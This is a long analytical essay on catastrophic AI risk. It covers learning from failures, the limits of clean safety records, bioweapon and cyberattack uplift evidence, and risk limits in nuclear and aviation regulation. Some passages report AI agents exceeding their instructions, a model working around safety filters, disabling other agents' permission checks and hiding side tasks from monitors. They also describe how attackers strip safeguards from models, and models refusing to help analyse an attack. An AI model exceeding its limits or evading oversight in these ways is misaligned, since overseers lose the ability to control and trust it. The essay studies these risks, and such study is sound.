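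Carlsmith adds that people do sometimes get difficult things right the first time, such as the Moon landing, usually by practising where less is at stake. Two months before the landing, the crew of Apollo 10 took a lander to within about 15 kilometres of the lunar surface and came back. The Moon was the same for the rehearsal as for the landing, but a test of whether an AI would seize power is safe only if the AI cannot succeed, and a sufficiently capable AI may recognise that it is being tested. For Carlsmith, the central question is therefore whether people can learn enough from low-stakes trials, especially if the AI is working against them.

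Christiano's reply is most convincing for faults that appear first, and openly, in weaker systems. If an agent clumsily exceeds its instructions, its developer has a chance to correct the habit before it appears in a more capable agent. The reply also applies to faults that researchers can provoke in a sealed laboratory. It applies much less to dangers that depend on a new level of ability. If today's model is too weak to help anyone build a weapon, its clean record is almost no evidence of how many people would misuse a model that could. Learning from failure also gives little protection when failures are hidden, or when the harm spreads faster than anyone can repair the fault.

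Companies may learn the right lesson from early failures and still not act on it. Christiano concedes that they can probably build valuable products without solving the underlying problem, in which case nothing forces them to solve it until it is too late. He thinks this makes the problem much harder for institutions, but not much harder scientifically. The history of leaded petrol suggests he is right to worry about institutions.

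Some developers plan to learn from small failures. Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers*, a 2025 essay on the company's research blog, compares a developer to a child bowling for the first time. The child will probably throw badly, but bumpers keep the ball in the lane. Developers would accept that they may build a model with the wrong aims, and would prioritize catching and correcting it. This is more realistic than counting on getting the model right the first time. However, the safeguards have to detect faults that the model may be hiding, and they could themselves fail without anyone noticing.

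Wentworth thinks any such process would almost certainly fail for an AI as capable as people. The examples in his essay show ways iteration can fail, but they do not justify that much confidence. *Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?*, a later reply, considers whether developers could start with an AI that is more or less under control and iterate carefully towards one that fully accepts correction. Even its author thinks trying this with a superintelligence would be reckless and would probably fail.

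### What a clean record can prove

Suppose that each release of a new model has a chance $p$ of causing a disaster, independently of the others. The chance of at least one disaster in $n$ releases is

$$1 - (1-p)^n.$$

If each release independently has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe over 30 releases is 26%. A risk that might seem tolerable for one product is much less tolerable across an industry that keeps releasing new ones.

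Häggström makes this point about the "Faust parameter", computer scientist Scott Aaronson's name for the highest probability of human extinction he would accept in exchange for the benefits of AI. Aaronson sets his at 2%. Häggström warns that if companies accepted a 2% risk for each new model, extinction would be more likely than not after a few dozen releases. To keep the total risk from 30 releases to 2%, each could carry a risk of only about 1 in 1,500.

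The multiplication assumes that each release carries an independent risk, but some risks come from uncertainty about a single fact. Before the first nuclear test in 1945, physicists were not quite certain that the explosion wouldn't ignite the atmosphere. Whether it could was a fixed fact, so once the first bomb had gone off without doing so, another of the same size added almost no risk. If the 1% chance of an AI disaster were entirely of this kind, the total chance after 30 releases would still be about 1%. But new models differ from old ones, so the true figure would lie somewhere between 1% and 26%.

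A century without a disaster rules out only yearly chances above about 3%, and a similar limit holds for any number of trials. If $n$ independent trials pass without a failure, the highest failure rate still compatible with that record at 95% confidence is the one for which such luck would have a 5% chance:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \quad\text{which gives}\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

A failure rate of 1 in 333 is still possible after 1,000 trials without a failure, and a rate of nearly 10% per release is still possible after 30 releases without one.

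| Chance of disaster per release | Chance of at least one disaster in 30 releases | Releases until a disaster is more likely than not | Clean releases needed to rule that chance out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 45% | 35 | About 150 |
| 1% | 26% | 69 | About 300 |
| 0.1% | 3% | 693 | About 3,000 |
| 1 in a million | 0.003% | About 693,000 | About 3 million |

For every rate in the table, a disaster becomes more likely than not well before a clean record is long enough to rule out that rate. A company that relied only on its record would therefore probably not learn the true rate until a disaster had happened.

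Computer scientists analyzed this problem for aircraft software in two 1993 papers, one by Ricky Butler and George Finelli and the other by Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini. The target for the most critical systems was no more than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. To show this by testing alone, at 95% confidence, engineers would have to run the software for three billion hours, or about 340,000 years, without a failure. With 10,000 copies running side by side, they would still need 34 years. Littlewood and Strigini also gave a rule of thumb for someone who starts with no other knowledge of a system. If it has run for some time without failing, it has about a 50% chance of running that long again without failing.

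AI companies have far more copies of their products running than aircraft makers do, but a day of heavy use without a disaster doesn't show that the next day will be safe. If a model holds a billion conversations in a day without contributing to a disaster, that record limits the rate to about three disasters per billion conversations. But the model will hold another billion tomorrow, so the same record is compatible with an average of about three disasters a day. Heavier use would lower the limit per conversation, but there would be more conversations each day, so the daily limit would stay the same.

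The conversations are also not independent draws from an unchanging pool, as the calculation assumes. Most users have no wish to harm anyone, so their conversations provide little evidence about the few who do. Those few search for a method that works rather than trying at random, and whoever finds one can reuse it or share it, which may raise the failure rate overnight from almost zero to almost 100%. Copies of one model also share the same faults, so a thousand conversations with it are not a thousand separate tests of what it would do in a situation that none of them included.

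The model itself also changes, and rocketry shows how much even a small change can matter. An article in The Space Review describes how workers rebuilding an Atlas launch pad left out a separate exhaust duct for the rocket's fuel pump, and the next rocket exploded just after its engines ignited. The article concludes that every flight is a test flight. The changes from one AI model to the next are much larger, so a developer can carry over only part of the old model's record. Deliberate attacks on the new model before release are more informative than ordinary use because testers can concentrate on the cases that matter most, but they still cannot try everything.

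### The ruin argument

*The Precautionary Principle*, a 2014 paper by Taleb and four co-authors, draws a sweeping conclusion from this kind of arithmetic. It uses "ruin" to mean a loss from which there is no recovery. Suppose a bet has a 99% chance of increasing a gambler's wealth by 5% and a 1% chance of taking all of it. The average gain per round is almost 4%, but a gambler who keeps staking everything has a 63% chance of being broke after 100 rounds, and with enough rounds ruin is practically certain. The average is misleading because it includes the winnings of lucky gamblers, which don't help the unlucky ones.

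Humanity is like a single gambler, who cannot keep playing after going broke. Taleb and his co-authors conclude that people should not weigh costs against benefits in the usual way when an action could ruin the whole world, and that anyone who wants to take such an action should first have to show that it is safe. They restrict this rule to harm that can spread everywhere, so they apply it to genetically modified crops but exempt nuclear power, whose accidents stay fairly local.

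The main weakness of the argument is that almost any action has some imaginable chance of ending in ruin. Carlsmith describes a small experiment near a supervolcano that might set off an eruption and kill everyone. Nobody could learn from that mistake, but this is no reason to cancel the experiment when all the evidence suggests it is harmless. Häggström, who is very worried about AI, makes a similar point about crossing the street. The chance that a pedestrian will set off a global catastrophe is not quite zero, since a wrong turn in Sarajevo in 1914 helped to start a world war.

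Restricting the rule to harm that can spread does not solve this. Plants spread, but the US National Academies found no substantiated evidence in 2016 that foods from genetically modified crops were less safe than others. The claim that ruin is certain also depends on endless releases at a risk that never falls. At a risk of one in a million per release, it would take hundreds of thousands of releases for the chance of disaster to reach 50%. If the first release carried a 1% risk and each later release carried half the risk of the one before, the total risk would stay below 2% however many releases followed. Holding back can be dangerous too. Aaronson accepts his 2% risk partly because he hopes that AI will protect humanity from other threats, and a rule against every chance of ruin would forbid both building AI and not building it.

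The argument is much stronger when someone has shown that ruin is plausible, not merely imaginable. The ExxonMobil engineer says that refinery assessors look for the worst "credible" scenario, which may include an exploding reactor but not a meteor hitting the plant. They can describe how a reactor could explode and check each step against experience or chemistry. The physicists of 1945 likewise calculated whether a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere, and one of them, Arthur Compton, reportedly would have left the project if the risk had come out above three in a million. The test went ahead in July 1945, and a 1946 report on the question still called further work "highly desirable".

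The engineer's evidence on human extinction by AI is a 2023 survey in which the median expert put the probability at 5% or 10%, depending on how the question was worded. The survey shows that many specialists take the danger seriously, but it doesn't lay out steps that an assessor could check. A mass-casualty event, which need not affect everyone, is easier to examine. To pass the refinery's test, critics would have to describe how a particular ability of an AI system could lead to many deaths, and which safeguards would have to fail for that to happen.

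## How could a frontier AI system contribute to mass deaths?

A model's answer or action can cause deaths only through a chain of further steps. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, describes such chains as a hazard, an event and a consequence. For biological weapons, the hazard is a model with dangerous knowledge, the event is the release of a pathogen, and the consequence is mass injury and death. Most of the disagreement is about how hard it is to get from the model's knowledge to the release.

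Chin notes that AI companies' own tests concentrate on three dangers: help with weapons of this kind, cyberattacks, and AI systems that escape human control.

### Biological and chemical weapons

Someone who wants to kill many people with a pathogen or a poison has to choose one, obtain the materials, make enough of it, and spread it so that it reaches people and still works. The plot has to stay secret throughout. If the weapon is a contagious pathogen, doctors and health agencies also have to fail to contain it.

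The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo struggled with these steps in the early 1990s, despite its fortune, trained scientists and laboratories. Its attempts to spread botulinum toxin and anthrax killed nobody, and the anthrax was a harmless strain. It had more success with the nerve agent sarin, but the plant it built to make sarin by the ton never worked properly. In March 1995 its members released a small, impure batch on the Tokyo subway. The attack killed 14 people and injured thousands, probably enough to count as a catastrophe under California's AI law, but the cult had hoped to kill far more people.

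Aum lacked expertise, among other things, and AI might supply it. Researchers use the term "uplift" for how much more a person can do with an AI system than with the other means available. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of uplift in a physical laboratory, which took place in Massachusetts in the summer of 2025. In the trial, 153 people with almost no laboratory experience had eight weeks to attempt five tasks that resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was harmless. Half of them had only the internet, while the other half could also use the best models of the time, with their safety filters switched off.

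Four people (5.2%) in the group with AI completed the three core tasks, compared with five (6.6%) in the group without it. The AI group had higher success rates on four of the five tasks and usually got further before failing, but none of the differences in task success was statistically significant. Hong and colleagues pooled the results and estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

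Experts had forecast that 27% of the AI group and 12% of the other group would finish. Because so few did, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. It is therefore weak evidence that the models gave no uplift, but fairly good evidence that they did not greatly expand what a novice could do. The participants had a fully equipped laboratory and a stock of materials, so the trial did not test whether AI helps people obtain materials or spread a weapon.

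Even a modest uplift could matter if it multiplied from one step to the next. If an attempt needs $n$ steps, and $q_i$ is the chance of success at each step once the earlier ones have succeeded, the chance that the whole attempt succeeds is

$$P = q_1 \times q_2 \times \dots \times q_n.$$

If an attempt has five steps and a 20% chance of success at each, the chance of completing all five is 1 in 3,125. Raising each chance 1.4 times, to 28%, raises the overall chance more than fivefold, to 1 in 581. The trial gives little sign of such compounding, since the same analysis estimated the uplift for the three core tasks together at only 1.3 times. The formula also supports the view that practical obstacles determine whether an attempt succeeds. If AI made four of the five steps certain but left the fifth with a 1 in 1,000 chance, the whole attempt would fail 999 times in 1,000.

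One explanation for the small uplift is tacit knowledge, the skill people gain by doing something rather than reading about it. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) gives another, based on the participants' notebooks and conversations with the models. In one task, participants had to make a choice at the computer before starting the laboratory work. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having chosen correctly, of whom only 12 succeeded. The notebooks show that only 29 of the 56 had used an approach that could have worked. The others had often received bad advice from a model. The success rate in the laboratory may therefore have been as high as 41% rather than 21%.

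Those 29 may have been the ablest participants, and the others might have failed even with good advice. But 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes, so trials with them could well find more uplift. The reanalysis came from RAND and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation whose scientists also dispute how much protection tacit knowledge provides. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026) argues that novices can learn basic techniques within weeks, and that the simplest kinds of misuse do not require expert judgement that takes years to acquire. The trial gives some reason to doubt this, since about 94% of the participants had not completed the core tasks after eight weeks of half-day sessions.

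AI helps much more with work done on a computer. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) cites a study of eight sets of digital biology tasks, in which novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet.

### What Anthropic's thresholds add

Evidence on newer models comes mainly from their developers. Anthropic has two capability thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with a basic technical education make or obtain a known weapon with catastrophic potential, and use it. It reaches CB-2 if it can replace the rare experts a well-funded team would need to develop a new weapon with that potential.

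In June 2026 Anthropic treated Mythos 5 as having reached CB-1, though it said it was hard to be sure. It concluded that the model fell short of CB-2, but called this "a much less clear and obvious judgment than with previous models". The strongest sign that the model was close to CB-2 came from a defensive exercise. Six biologists, each paired with a skilled AI user, had 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop from an engineered disease. Two of the three pairs without a plant-disease specialist outperformed all three pairs with one. Graders estimated that such plans would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI.

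Six pairs is a very small sample, and nobody tried out the plans. Anthropic also found that Mythos 5 was poor at open-ended invention and at recovering from serious errors, both of which matter in developing a new weapon. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1, published in September, reached the same two verdicts. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination*, an outside assessment of the public evidence, points out how much these verdicts depend on exercises with human participants.

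These findings are compatible with the Massachusetts trial. Hong and colleagues measured how well novices could do hands-on work with 2025 models, whereas Anthropic mostly measured how well people, many of them experts, could plan with 2026 models. Together, the studies suggest that AI now speeds up planning and digital work considerably. They do not show that it can enable a novice to produce a weapon, and none of them tested whether anyone could spread one.

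People who already have laboratories may be best able to use AI to develop biological weapons. Último Segundo's *Anthropic bloqueia tentativas de criar armas biológicas com IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic interrupted several attempts by scientists to use its models for research that could contribute to biological weapons. Some suspicious requests apparently came from state laboratories abroad, according to enikos.gr's *New York Times*, a Greek summary of the newspaper's analysis. Anthropic thinks a sophisticated state that tried hard would have a significant chance of getting Mythos 5 without its safeguards, for example by stealing it.

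The Stanford biologist Drew Endy told the New York Times that chatbots currently have a relatively limited effect on biological risk. He expects this to change with models designed for biological research, some of which learn directly from DNA. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* describes how researchers used two such models to design 16 working viruses. These viruses infect bacteria rather than people, but they show that AI can help design viruses as well as explain known methods.

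### Cyberattacks on systems that lives depend on

To kill people through a computer network, an attacker has to find a weakness, get in, and move from office computers to the systems that run machinery or support patients. The attack must then do harm before staff can stop it or work around it.

AI's effect on the early steps is well established. The UK's AI Security Institute tests models on a simulated company network, where a complete attack takes 32 steps. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts, and in May a newer version completed it in 6 of 10. The simulated network has no security staff defending it, so a well-defended company would be a harder target.

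In September 2026 OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra its highest cybersecurity rating, "Critical", which no earlier OpenAI model had received. The company's 2025 policy reserved this rating for models that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a general goal. The rating describes what the model can do, much of which would not kill anyone.

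Human hackers have already attacked physical systems. *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (2026) describes two cases. In one, malicious software called Industroyer caused a one-hour blackout in Kyiv. In the other, hackers used a program called Triton to try to disable the safety systems of a Saudi petrochemical plant, and failed only by luck. Triton was potentially much more dangerous, because if a safety system is disabled and nobody notices, the plant's next fault can become a disaster.

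No known cyberattack has killed dozens of people at once, and investigators have linked very few individual deaths to cyberattacks. In 2020 a patient died after a ransomware attack on a hospital in Düsseldorf diverted her ambulance to another city, but prosecutors could not establish that the delay had killed her. After a 2024 attack on a company that tests blood for London hospitals, one hospital trust found that a long wait for a test result had contributed to a patient's death.

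Statistical estimates of the toll are higher. The health economists Claire McGlave, Hannah Neprash and Sayeh Nikpay estimated that ransomware attacks on American hospitals killed between 42 and 67 Medicare patients from 2016 to 2021. But those deaths came from many attacks over six years, so they would not count as a catastrophe under state laws that require the deaths to come from a single incident.

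AI could make cyberattacks deadlier, mainly by letting a few people attack many targets at once. When one hospital loses its computers, ambulances can go to another, but they may have nowhere to go if every hospital in a region is under attack. This is plausible, though no real attack has demonstrated it. People could limit the harm, since engineers can restore power by hand, nurses can return to paper records, and defenders can use AI to find and repair the weaknesses attackers would exploit.

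### AI agents outside human control

An agent could also cause deaths without anyone asking it to. It would have to exceed its instructions, gain access to something dangerous, and do serious harm before people stopped it. In the breaches of 2026, agents exceeded their instructions and broke into outside systems, but nothing suggests they were trying to hurt anyone.

In ordinary use such behaviour is rarer and milder. Anthropic monitored its internal use of Mythos 5.1 and found that the model sometimes worked around safety filters or started other agents with their permission checks disabled. These cases made up less than 0.01% of the monitored responses, and in each one the model was trying to complete the user's task. Anthropic found no openly malicious acts and no long-running deception.

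A rate just below 0.01% would still mean almost 100 cases per million responses. Anthropic also warned that the model was unusually good at controlling what appears in its written reasoning and carrying out hidden side tasks, which may make it harder to monitor. Anthropic now rates the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' own misaligned actions as "low", up from "very low", because the year's incidents made it less certain.

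An agent would still need some means of killing people. Homeland Security Newswire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* points out that there is no public evidence of an agent starting a biological weapons project on its own, obtaining the materials or releasing a pathogen. An agent that tried would face the same obstacles as a terrorist, and would also have to persuade people to do the physical work or take control of machines that could do it. A cyberattack would not require that physical work. It might not require an intention to harm either, since an agent could shut down a hospital's computers because they interfered with a harmless goal it was pursuing.

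Several critics consider the fear of rogue AI a distraction. According to the Breakthrough Journal, every high-profile incident involved models in training or in tests designed to push them to their limits, and there is no clear evidence of dangerous misalignment in commercial models with reasonable safeguards. The released model GPT-5.6 Sol did take part in the Hugging Face attack, but it did so in a test with reduced safeguards. These incidents are as far from mass deaths as the critics suggest.

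The journal also criticizes the more extreme scenarios. It cites a 2025 RAND study that found that there are too few nuclear warheads to cause human extinction, but that an AI might cause it by secretly producing powerful greenhouse gases. The journal asks why an AI that could secretly take over so much industry could not build more warheads instead. This is a fair objection to any scenario that simply assumes an AI can control factories. It is weaker against scenarios of smaller disasters, and the journal accepts that people could use AI to do terrible damage.

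### The Belfer Center's scenarios

In October 2026 Harvard's Belfer Center published a "pre-mortem" of an imagined major terrorist attack that used AI, asking how it had happened. In an interview with the Harvard Gazette, Casper names biological, chemical and cyber attacks as the main concerns. He expects the AI involved to be either an open-weight model, which anyone can download, or a poorly safeguarded closed model, which runs only on its developer's servers.

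An attacker would trick a closed model into doing something its safeguards should prevent, such as helping to design a virology experiment or automating a hack. A developer can make this difficult by removing dangerous material from the training data, training the model to refuse, and monitoring conversations and users. Casper worries about the closed models whose developers leave out some of these measures.

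An attacker who downloads an open-weight model can run it outside its developer's control. Some of these models already comply with harmful requests, and an attacker can train others to stop refusing for at most a few thousand dollars. Attackers can also use a version someone else has altered. Casper says Hugging Face hosts about 15,000 such models. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also says that users can easily disable external safeguards, and that the best open models are only several months behind the best closed ones. In October, Casper expected an open-weight model to match the hacking skills of Mythos 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol by around Christmas.

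Most of those 15,000 models are probably far too weak to help with a weapon, so the number is better evidence of how easy it is to remove safeguards than of how dangerous the models are. Open models are also useful to defenders. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) reports that commercial models refused to help Hugging Face analyse the July attack because the evidence contained real attack commands. The company completed the analysis with an open-weight model on its own computers.

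Casper thinks there are credible risks "within months, or a year or two, if not now". He is more certain about cyberattacks, where models have already shown what they can do, than about biological and chemical attacks, where there is less open research and no major incident to study.

### How much do the practical obstacles matter?

Many terrorism researchers think AI makes less difference than these scenarios suggest. Homeland Security Newswire's *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats?* argues that terrorists have historically preferred tools that are cheap, reliable and easy to adapt, and finds little evidence that AI has made them significantly more capable. *History of Hype and the Possibility of a Dystopian Future*, from the same outlet, notes that the terrorists who experimented with weapons of mass destruction after the attacks of September 2001 produced only crude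 ones that killed few people, but it argues that AI and genetic engineering may now change this.

*Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) predicts that AI planning help will increase both the number of attempted attacks and the share that succeed, because more people could prepare a competent attack alone. It predicts a smaller effect on the harm each attack does, because major barriers to carrying out an attack remain. If so, AI would lead to more attacks without making the worst ones much deadlier, and deaths from the rare, largest attacks would grow less than deaths from smaller, more common ones.

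That would still be a serious change, and there are signs that it has begun. Homeland Security Newswire's *Terrorists Aren’t Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* draws on interviews with 27 former members of Boko Haram, a jihadist group in Nigeria. They said the group had used leading AI systems since 2023 to make its bombs deadlier, plan new tactics and study failed attacks. Their accounts do not show how many more people died because of AI, and the article notes that such uses have not yet led to the mass-casualty attacks that AI companies fear. It also reports that in November 2026 the US Government Accountability Office got ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok to produce viable plans for terrorist attacks.

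Breaking Defense (2026) recommends that AI companies take conventional attacks about as seriously as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear ones. Groups like Boko Haram already have weapons, recruits and experience, so many of the obstacles that stopped Aum Shinrikyo's biological programme do not apply to them. They have killed dozens of people in a single attack without AI, and even modest help could make such attacks more frequent. However, an attack that kills a million people would almost certainly require something that spreads, such as a contagious pathogen, and the evidence that AI can overcome the practical obstacles to such an attack is still weak.

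## How do nuclear power and aviation keep disasters rare?

Even if an AI disaster is unlikely, someone has to decide whether the risk is tolerable. Nuclear and aviation engineers have made such decisions for decades. They agree on a tolerable level of risk, estimate whether a design meets it, add safeguards in case the estimate is wrong, and need a regulator's approval before the plant or aircraft can operate. These methods failed at Fukushima in 2011 and with the Boeing 737 MAX in 2018 and 2019, so anyone who recommends them for AI has to explain both failures.

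### How rare is rare enough?

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) adopted two numerical safety goals in 1986. For people living within a mile of a plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should be no more than 0.1% of the risk from all other accidents. For people within ten miles, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant should be no more than 0.1% of the risk from all other causes. Guidance that the NRC has endorsed for new kinds of reactor translates these goals into yearly risks of 1 in 2 million for prompt death and 1 in 500,000 for fatal cancer.

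Nobody can observe risks that small, so the NRC uses two substitutes that engineers can calculate. Severe damage to a reactor's core should happen less than once in 10,000 years of operation, and a large release of radioactivity before people nearby have evacuated should happen less than once in 100,000 years. According to the NRC's 2025 history, *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, the policy statement itself has not changed since 1986.

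The core-damage figure is a benchmark, and American operators do not have to prove they meet it. The NRC's commissioners decided in 1990 that the estimates were too uncertain to serve as licensing standards, and in 2000 the agency insisted that its safety goals are "goals" and not limits. Operators get a licence by complying with detailed regulations, and the NRC uses the goals mainly to judge whether those regulations are strict enough. Outsiders often assume these figures have more force. Behrens and Özcan's *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, a think-tank comparison of AI with four other industries, treats the core-damage figure as something operators must prove they meet.

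The best-known number in aviation is one in a billion. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) calls a system failure catastrophic if it could kill two or more people, usually by destroying the aircraft. Under the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), each such failure should have an average probability of about one in a billion per flight hour, or less. The figure comes from the British officials who certified Concorde. They started from a rate of about one severe accident per million flight hours and estimated that faults in aircraft systems caused a tenth of them. Then they assumed that an aircraft has at most 100 ways for such faults to end in catastrophe, and divided the allowance equally:

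$$\frac{1}{1{,}000{,}000} \times \frac{1}{10} \times \frac{1}{100} = \frac{1}{1{,}000{,}000{,}000}.$$

If an airliner had 100 such failures, each exactly at the limit, a fleet flying 10 million hours a year would suffer one catastrophe a year. The FAA warns that the limit is not a target for accidents. The limit supplements a stricter rule that no single failure may cause a catastrophe, however improbable that failure is. A design that meets the limit can still be unacceptable if experience indicates that the failure can happen.

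Neither agency's figures distinguish an accident that kills 50 people from one that kills 5,000. The FAA's top category starts at two deaths, and the NRC's goals limit the risk to an individual, so they are the same for a plant near a city as for one in a desert. F.R. Farmer of the UK Atomic Energy Authority suggested a different approach in 1967, a curve on which larger releases of radioactivity had to be rarer. Regulators of chemical plants and dams now use similar curves for deaths. An F-N curve limits $F$, the yearly frequency of accidents that kill at least $N$ people, usually in the form

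$$F(N) \le \frac{C}{N^{a}},$$

where $C$ sets the overall strictness and $a$ sets how quickly the limit tightens as deaths rise. If $a$ is 1, an accident with ten times as many deaths must be ten times as rare. A Dutch guideline for chemical plants uses 2, which makes it a hundred times as rare. The NRC's advisers proposed a milder form of this aversion in 1980, under which 1,000 early deaths in one accident would have counted as about 4,000, but the commission left it out of the final goals.

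In 2001 Britain's Health and Safety Executive suggested that an accident killing 50 or more people at a major industrial site is intolerable if it is likely to happen more than once in 5,000 years. American state AI laws define a catastrophe using almost the same number of casualties, but they set no maximum frequency.

British law also requires employers to keep reducing risk below any such limit until it is "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. An operator can refuse a further safeguard only if its cost would be grossly out of proportion to the risk it removes. So a plant that already meets every numerical target must still install a cheap valve that would make it safer. The drawback is that regulators have to judge each plant individually.

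The United States has a related rule that radiation must be kept "as low as is reasonably achievable", which the NRC proposed abandoning in July 2026. The Washington Examiner's *Nuclear regulators remove requirement to keep radiation ‘as low as is reasonably achievable’* connects the proposal with the Trump administration's drive to build reactors, partly to meet AI's demand for electricity. Despite the headline, the rule is still in force. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2026) lists February 2027 as the date for the final version of the proposal.

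People accept far higher risks when they volunteer for them. According to a review by a former ExxonMobil engineer, published by MIRI, NASA's limit for a crewed mission is a 1 in 270 chance of killing the crew, but nearly 1% of crewed launches have failed.

The engineer also cites the limit of three in a million that Arthur Compton supposedly set on the chance of a bomb igniting the atmosphere. This story is poor evidence that the Manhattan Project worked to a numerical limit. The figure comes from a 1959 magazine article by the novelist Pearl Buck, who had interviewed Compton and gave the figure in her own words. Compton's memoir, published three years earlier, gives no number and sets a stricter condition, which was that the physicists had to establish that a bomb could not ignite the air or the sea. Hans Bethe, who worked on the calculations, wrote in 1976 that ignition was impossible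 and not a matter of probability.

### Estimating a disaster that has not happened

Engineers use probabilistic risk assessment to judge whether a reactor meets the core-damage benchmark, because checking by observation would take 10,000 years. They estimate the frequency of a disaster from the frequencies of smaller failures, which happen often enough to count.

An event tree starts with an initiating event, such as the loss of outside power, and branches at each safeguard according to whether the safeguard works. Each path ends in safety or in some degree of damage. A fault tree works backwards from one failure in the event tree, such as the loss of emergency power, to the faults that could cause it. Engineers multiply the probabilities of these faults if several must occur together to cause the failure, and add them as an approximation if any one is enough.

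Suppose that a reactor loses outside power once in 100 years and has two emergency generators, each of which fails 1 time in 1,000. If the failures are independent, the reactor will lose all power with a yearly frequency of

$$\frac{1}{100} \times \frac{1}{1{,}000} \times \frac{1}{1{,}000} = \frac{1}{100{,}000{,}000}.$$

But the generators may share a fuel tank, a room or a careless mechanic. A common-cause failure is one cause that disables several safeguards at once. If 5% of the first generator's failures also disable the second, the frequency becomes

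$$\frac{1}{100} \times \frac{1}{1{,}000} \times \left(0.05 + 0.95 \times \frac{1}{1{,}000}\right) \approx \frac{1}{2{,}000{,}000},$$

which is about 50 times higher. Adding a third generator of the same kind hardly helps if the shared cause disables that one too.

| Emergency generators | Yearly chance of losing all power if failures are independent | Yearly chance if 5% of the first generator's failures disable all the others |
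|---|---|---|
| One | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Two | 1 in 100 million | About 1 in 2 million |
| Three | 1 in 100 billion | About 1 in 2 million |

With three generators, an engineer who overlooked the shared cause would underestimate the danger by a factor of about 50,000. The remedy is a different kind of backup in a different place. In 1989, debris from a shattered engine disabled all three hydraulic systems that worked the controls of a DC-10 airliner over Iowa, and the crash killed 112 of the 296 people on board. The FAA now tells manufacturers to look for anything that could make several systems fail together, including fire, a shared sensor or a mistake in the original specification.

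The first full assessment of this kind for American reactors was the Reactor Safety Study of 1975. It estimated that a reactor's core would melt about once in 20,000 years of operation, and found that small leaks and human errors were more dangerous than the huge pipe breaks that worried regulators most. Its summary also claimed that 100 reactors were about as likely as meteorites to kill 1,000 people. Outside reviewers praised the method in 1978 but thought the study had greatly understated its uncertainty, and in January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the summary. Two months later, the kind of accident the study had warned about happened at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, where a stuck valve and a series of operator errors melted about half of a reactor's core.

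The estimates leave out some dangers. The NRC left sabotage and the theft of nuclear material out of its safety goals because it saw no basis for measuring those risks. Its advisers also wanted a separate goal for how well staff run a plant, but nobody had worked out how to express one. The FAA does not think it is feasible to quantify pilots' mistakes.

### Safeguards in case the estimate is wrong

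The NRC's advisers doubted that anyone could demonstrate a melt frequency much below 1 in 10,000, because of earthquakes, sabotage and multiple failures. So they wanted the containment, the thick shell around the reactor, to prevent a large release in at least nine out of ten core melts, even if the estimated chance of a melt was tiny. Engineers call this layering of protections "defence in depth". At Three Mile Island, the containment held and very little radioactivity escaped. The reactor that exploded at Chernobyl in 1986 had no comparable shell.

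In Britain, an operator must also submit a written argument that its plant is safe, called a safety case. Safety cases developed out of British nuclear licensing after a reactor fire at Windscale in 1957, and spread to other industries after further accidents. The worst of these was in 1988, when explosions and fire killed 167 people on the Piper Alpha oil platform in the North Sea. Lord Cullen's inquiry recommended that every offshore operator submit a safety case, and the government made this compulsory in 1992.

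A safety case starts from a claim, for example that an offshore platform is safe enough to operate. Its writers divide the claim into smaller ones, such as that a gas fire could not cut the crew off from the lifeboats, and support each with evidence from tests, calculations or drills. A regulator can then challenge the argument at its weakest point. The operator bears the burden of proof, but the writers may be tempted to collect evidence for a conclusion they have already reached. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. An official review found that its safety case had missed the danger, largely because the people who wrote it assumed that an aircraft with such a long record was safe anyway. Touzet and colleagues warn that safety cases cannot replace risk models, since a good argument for one conclusion may not cover every way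 things could go wrong.

Reactors and airliners also need official approval before they enter service. In the United States, reactor approval is becoming easier to get. In July 2026 the NRC proposed to remove "unnecessary conservatism" from its rules and let companies start some site work earlier. An October rule lets applicants reuse safety data from military and Energy Department projects, according to FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD data*. The agency promises to keep reviewing each design independently, but a commissioner told Congress in May that it had lost its most experienced staff. The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* (2026) reports that another rule would cut back the work of the NRC's independent safety advisers. That rule is due to take effect in February 2027 unless it meets serious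 objections.

At the same time, the agency is giving risk estimates a larger role. *Navigating Nuclear* (Campbell, 2026) describes a new optional route to a licence, approved in March, that makes probabilistic assessment central and lets applicants propose their own measures of risk. Fewer independent reviewers may therefore have to check more ambitious calculations. Supporters of the changes reply that slow licensing also causes harm. The NRC's advisers estimated in 1980 that pollution from a coal plant kills between 10 and 200 people for every 10 billion kilowatt-hours it generates, roughly what a large reactor produces in 15 months.

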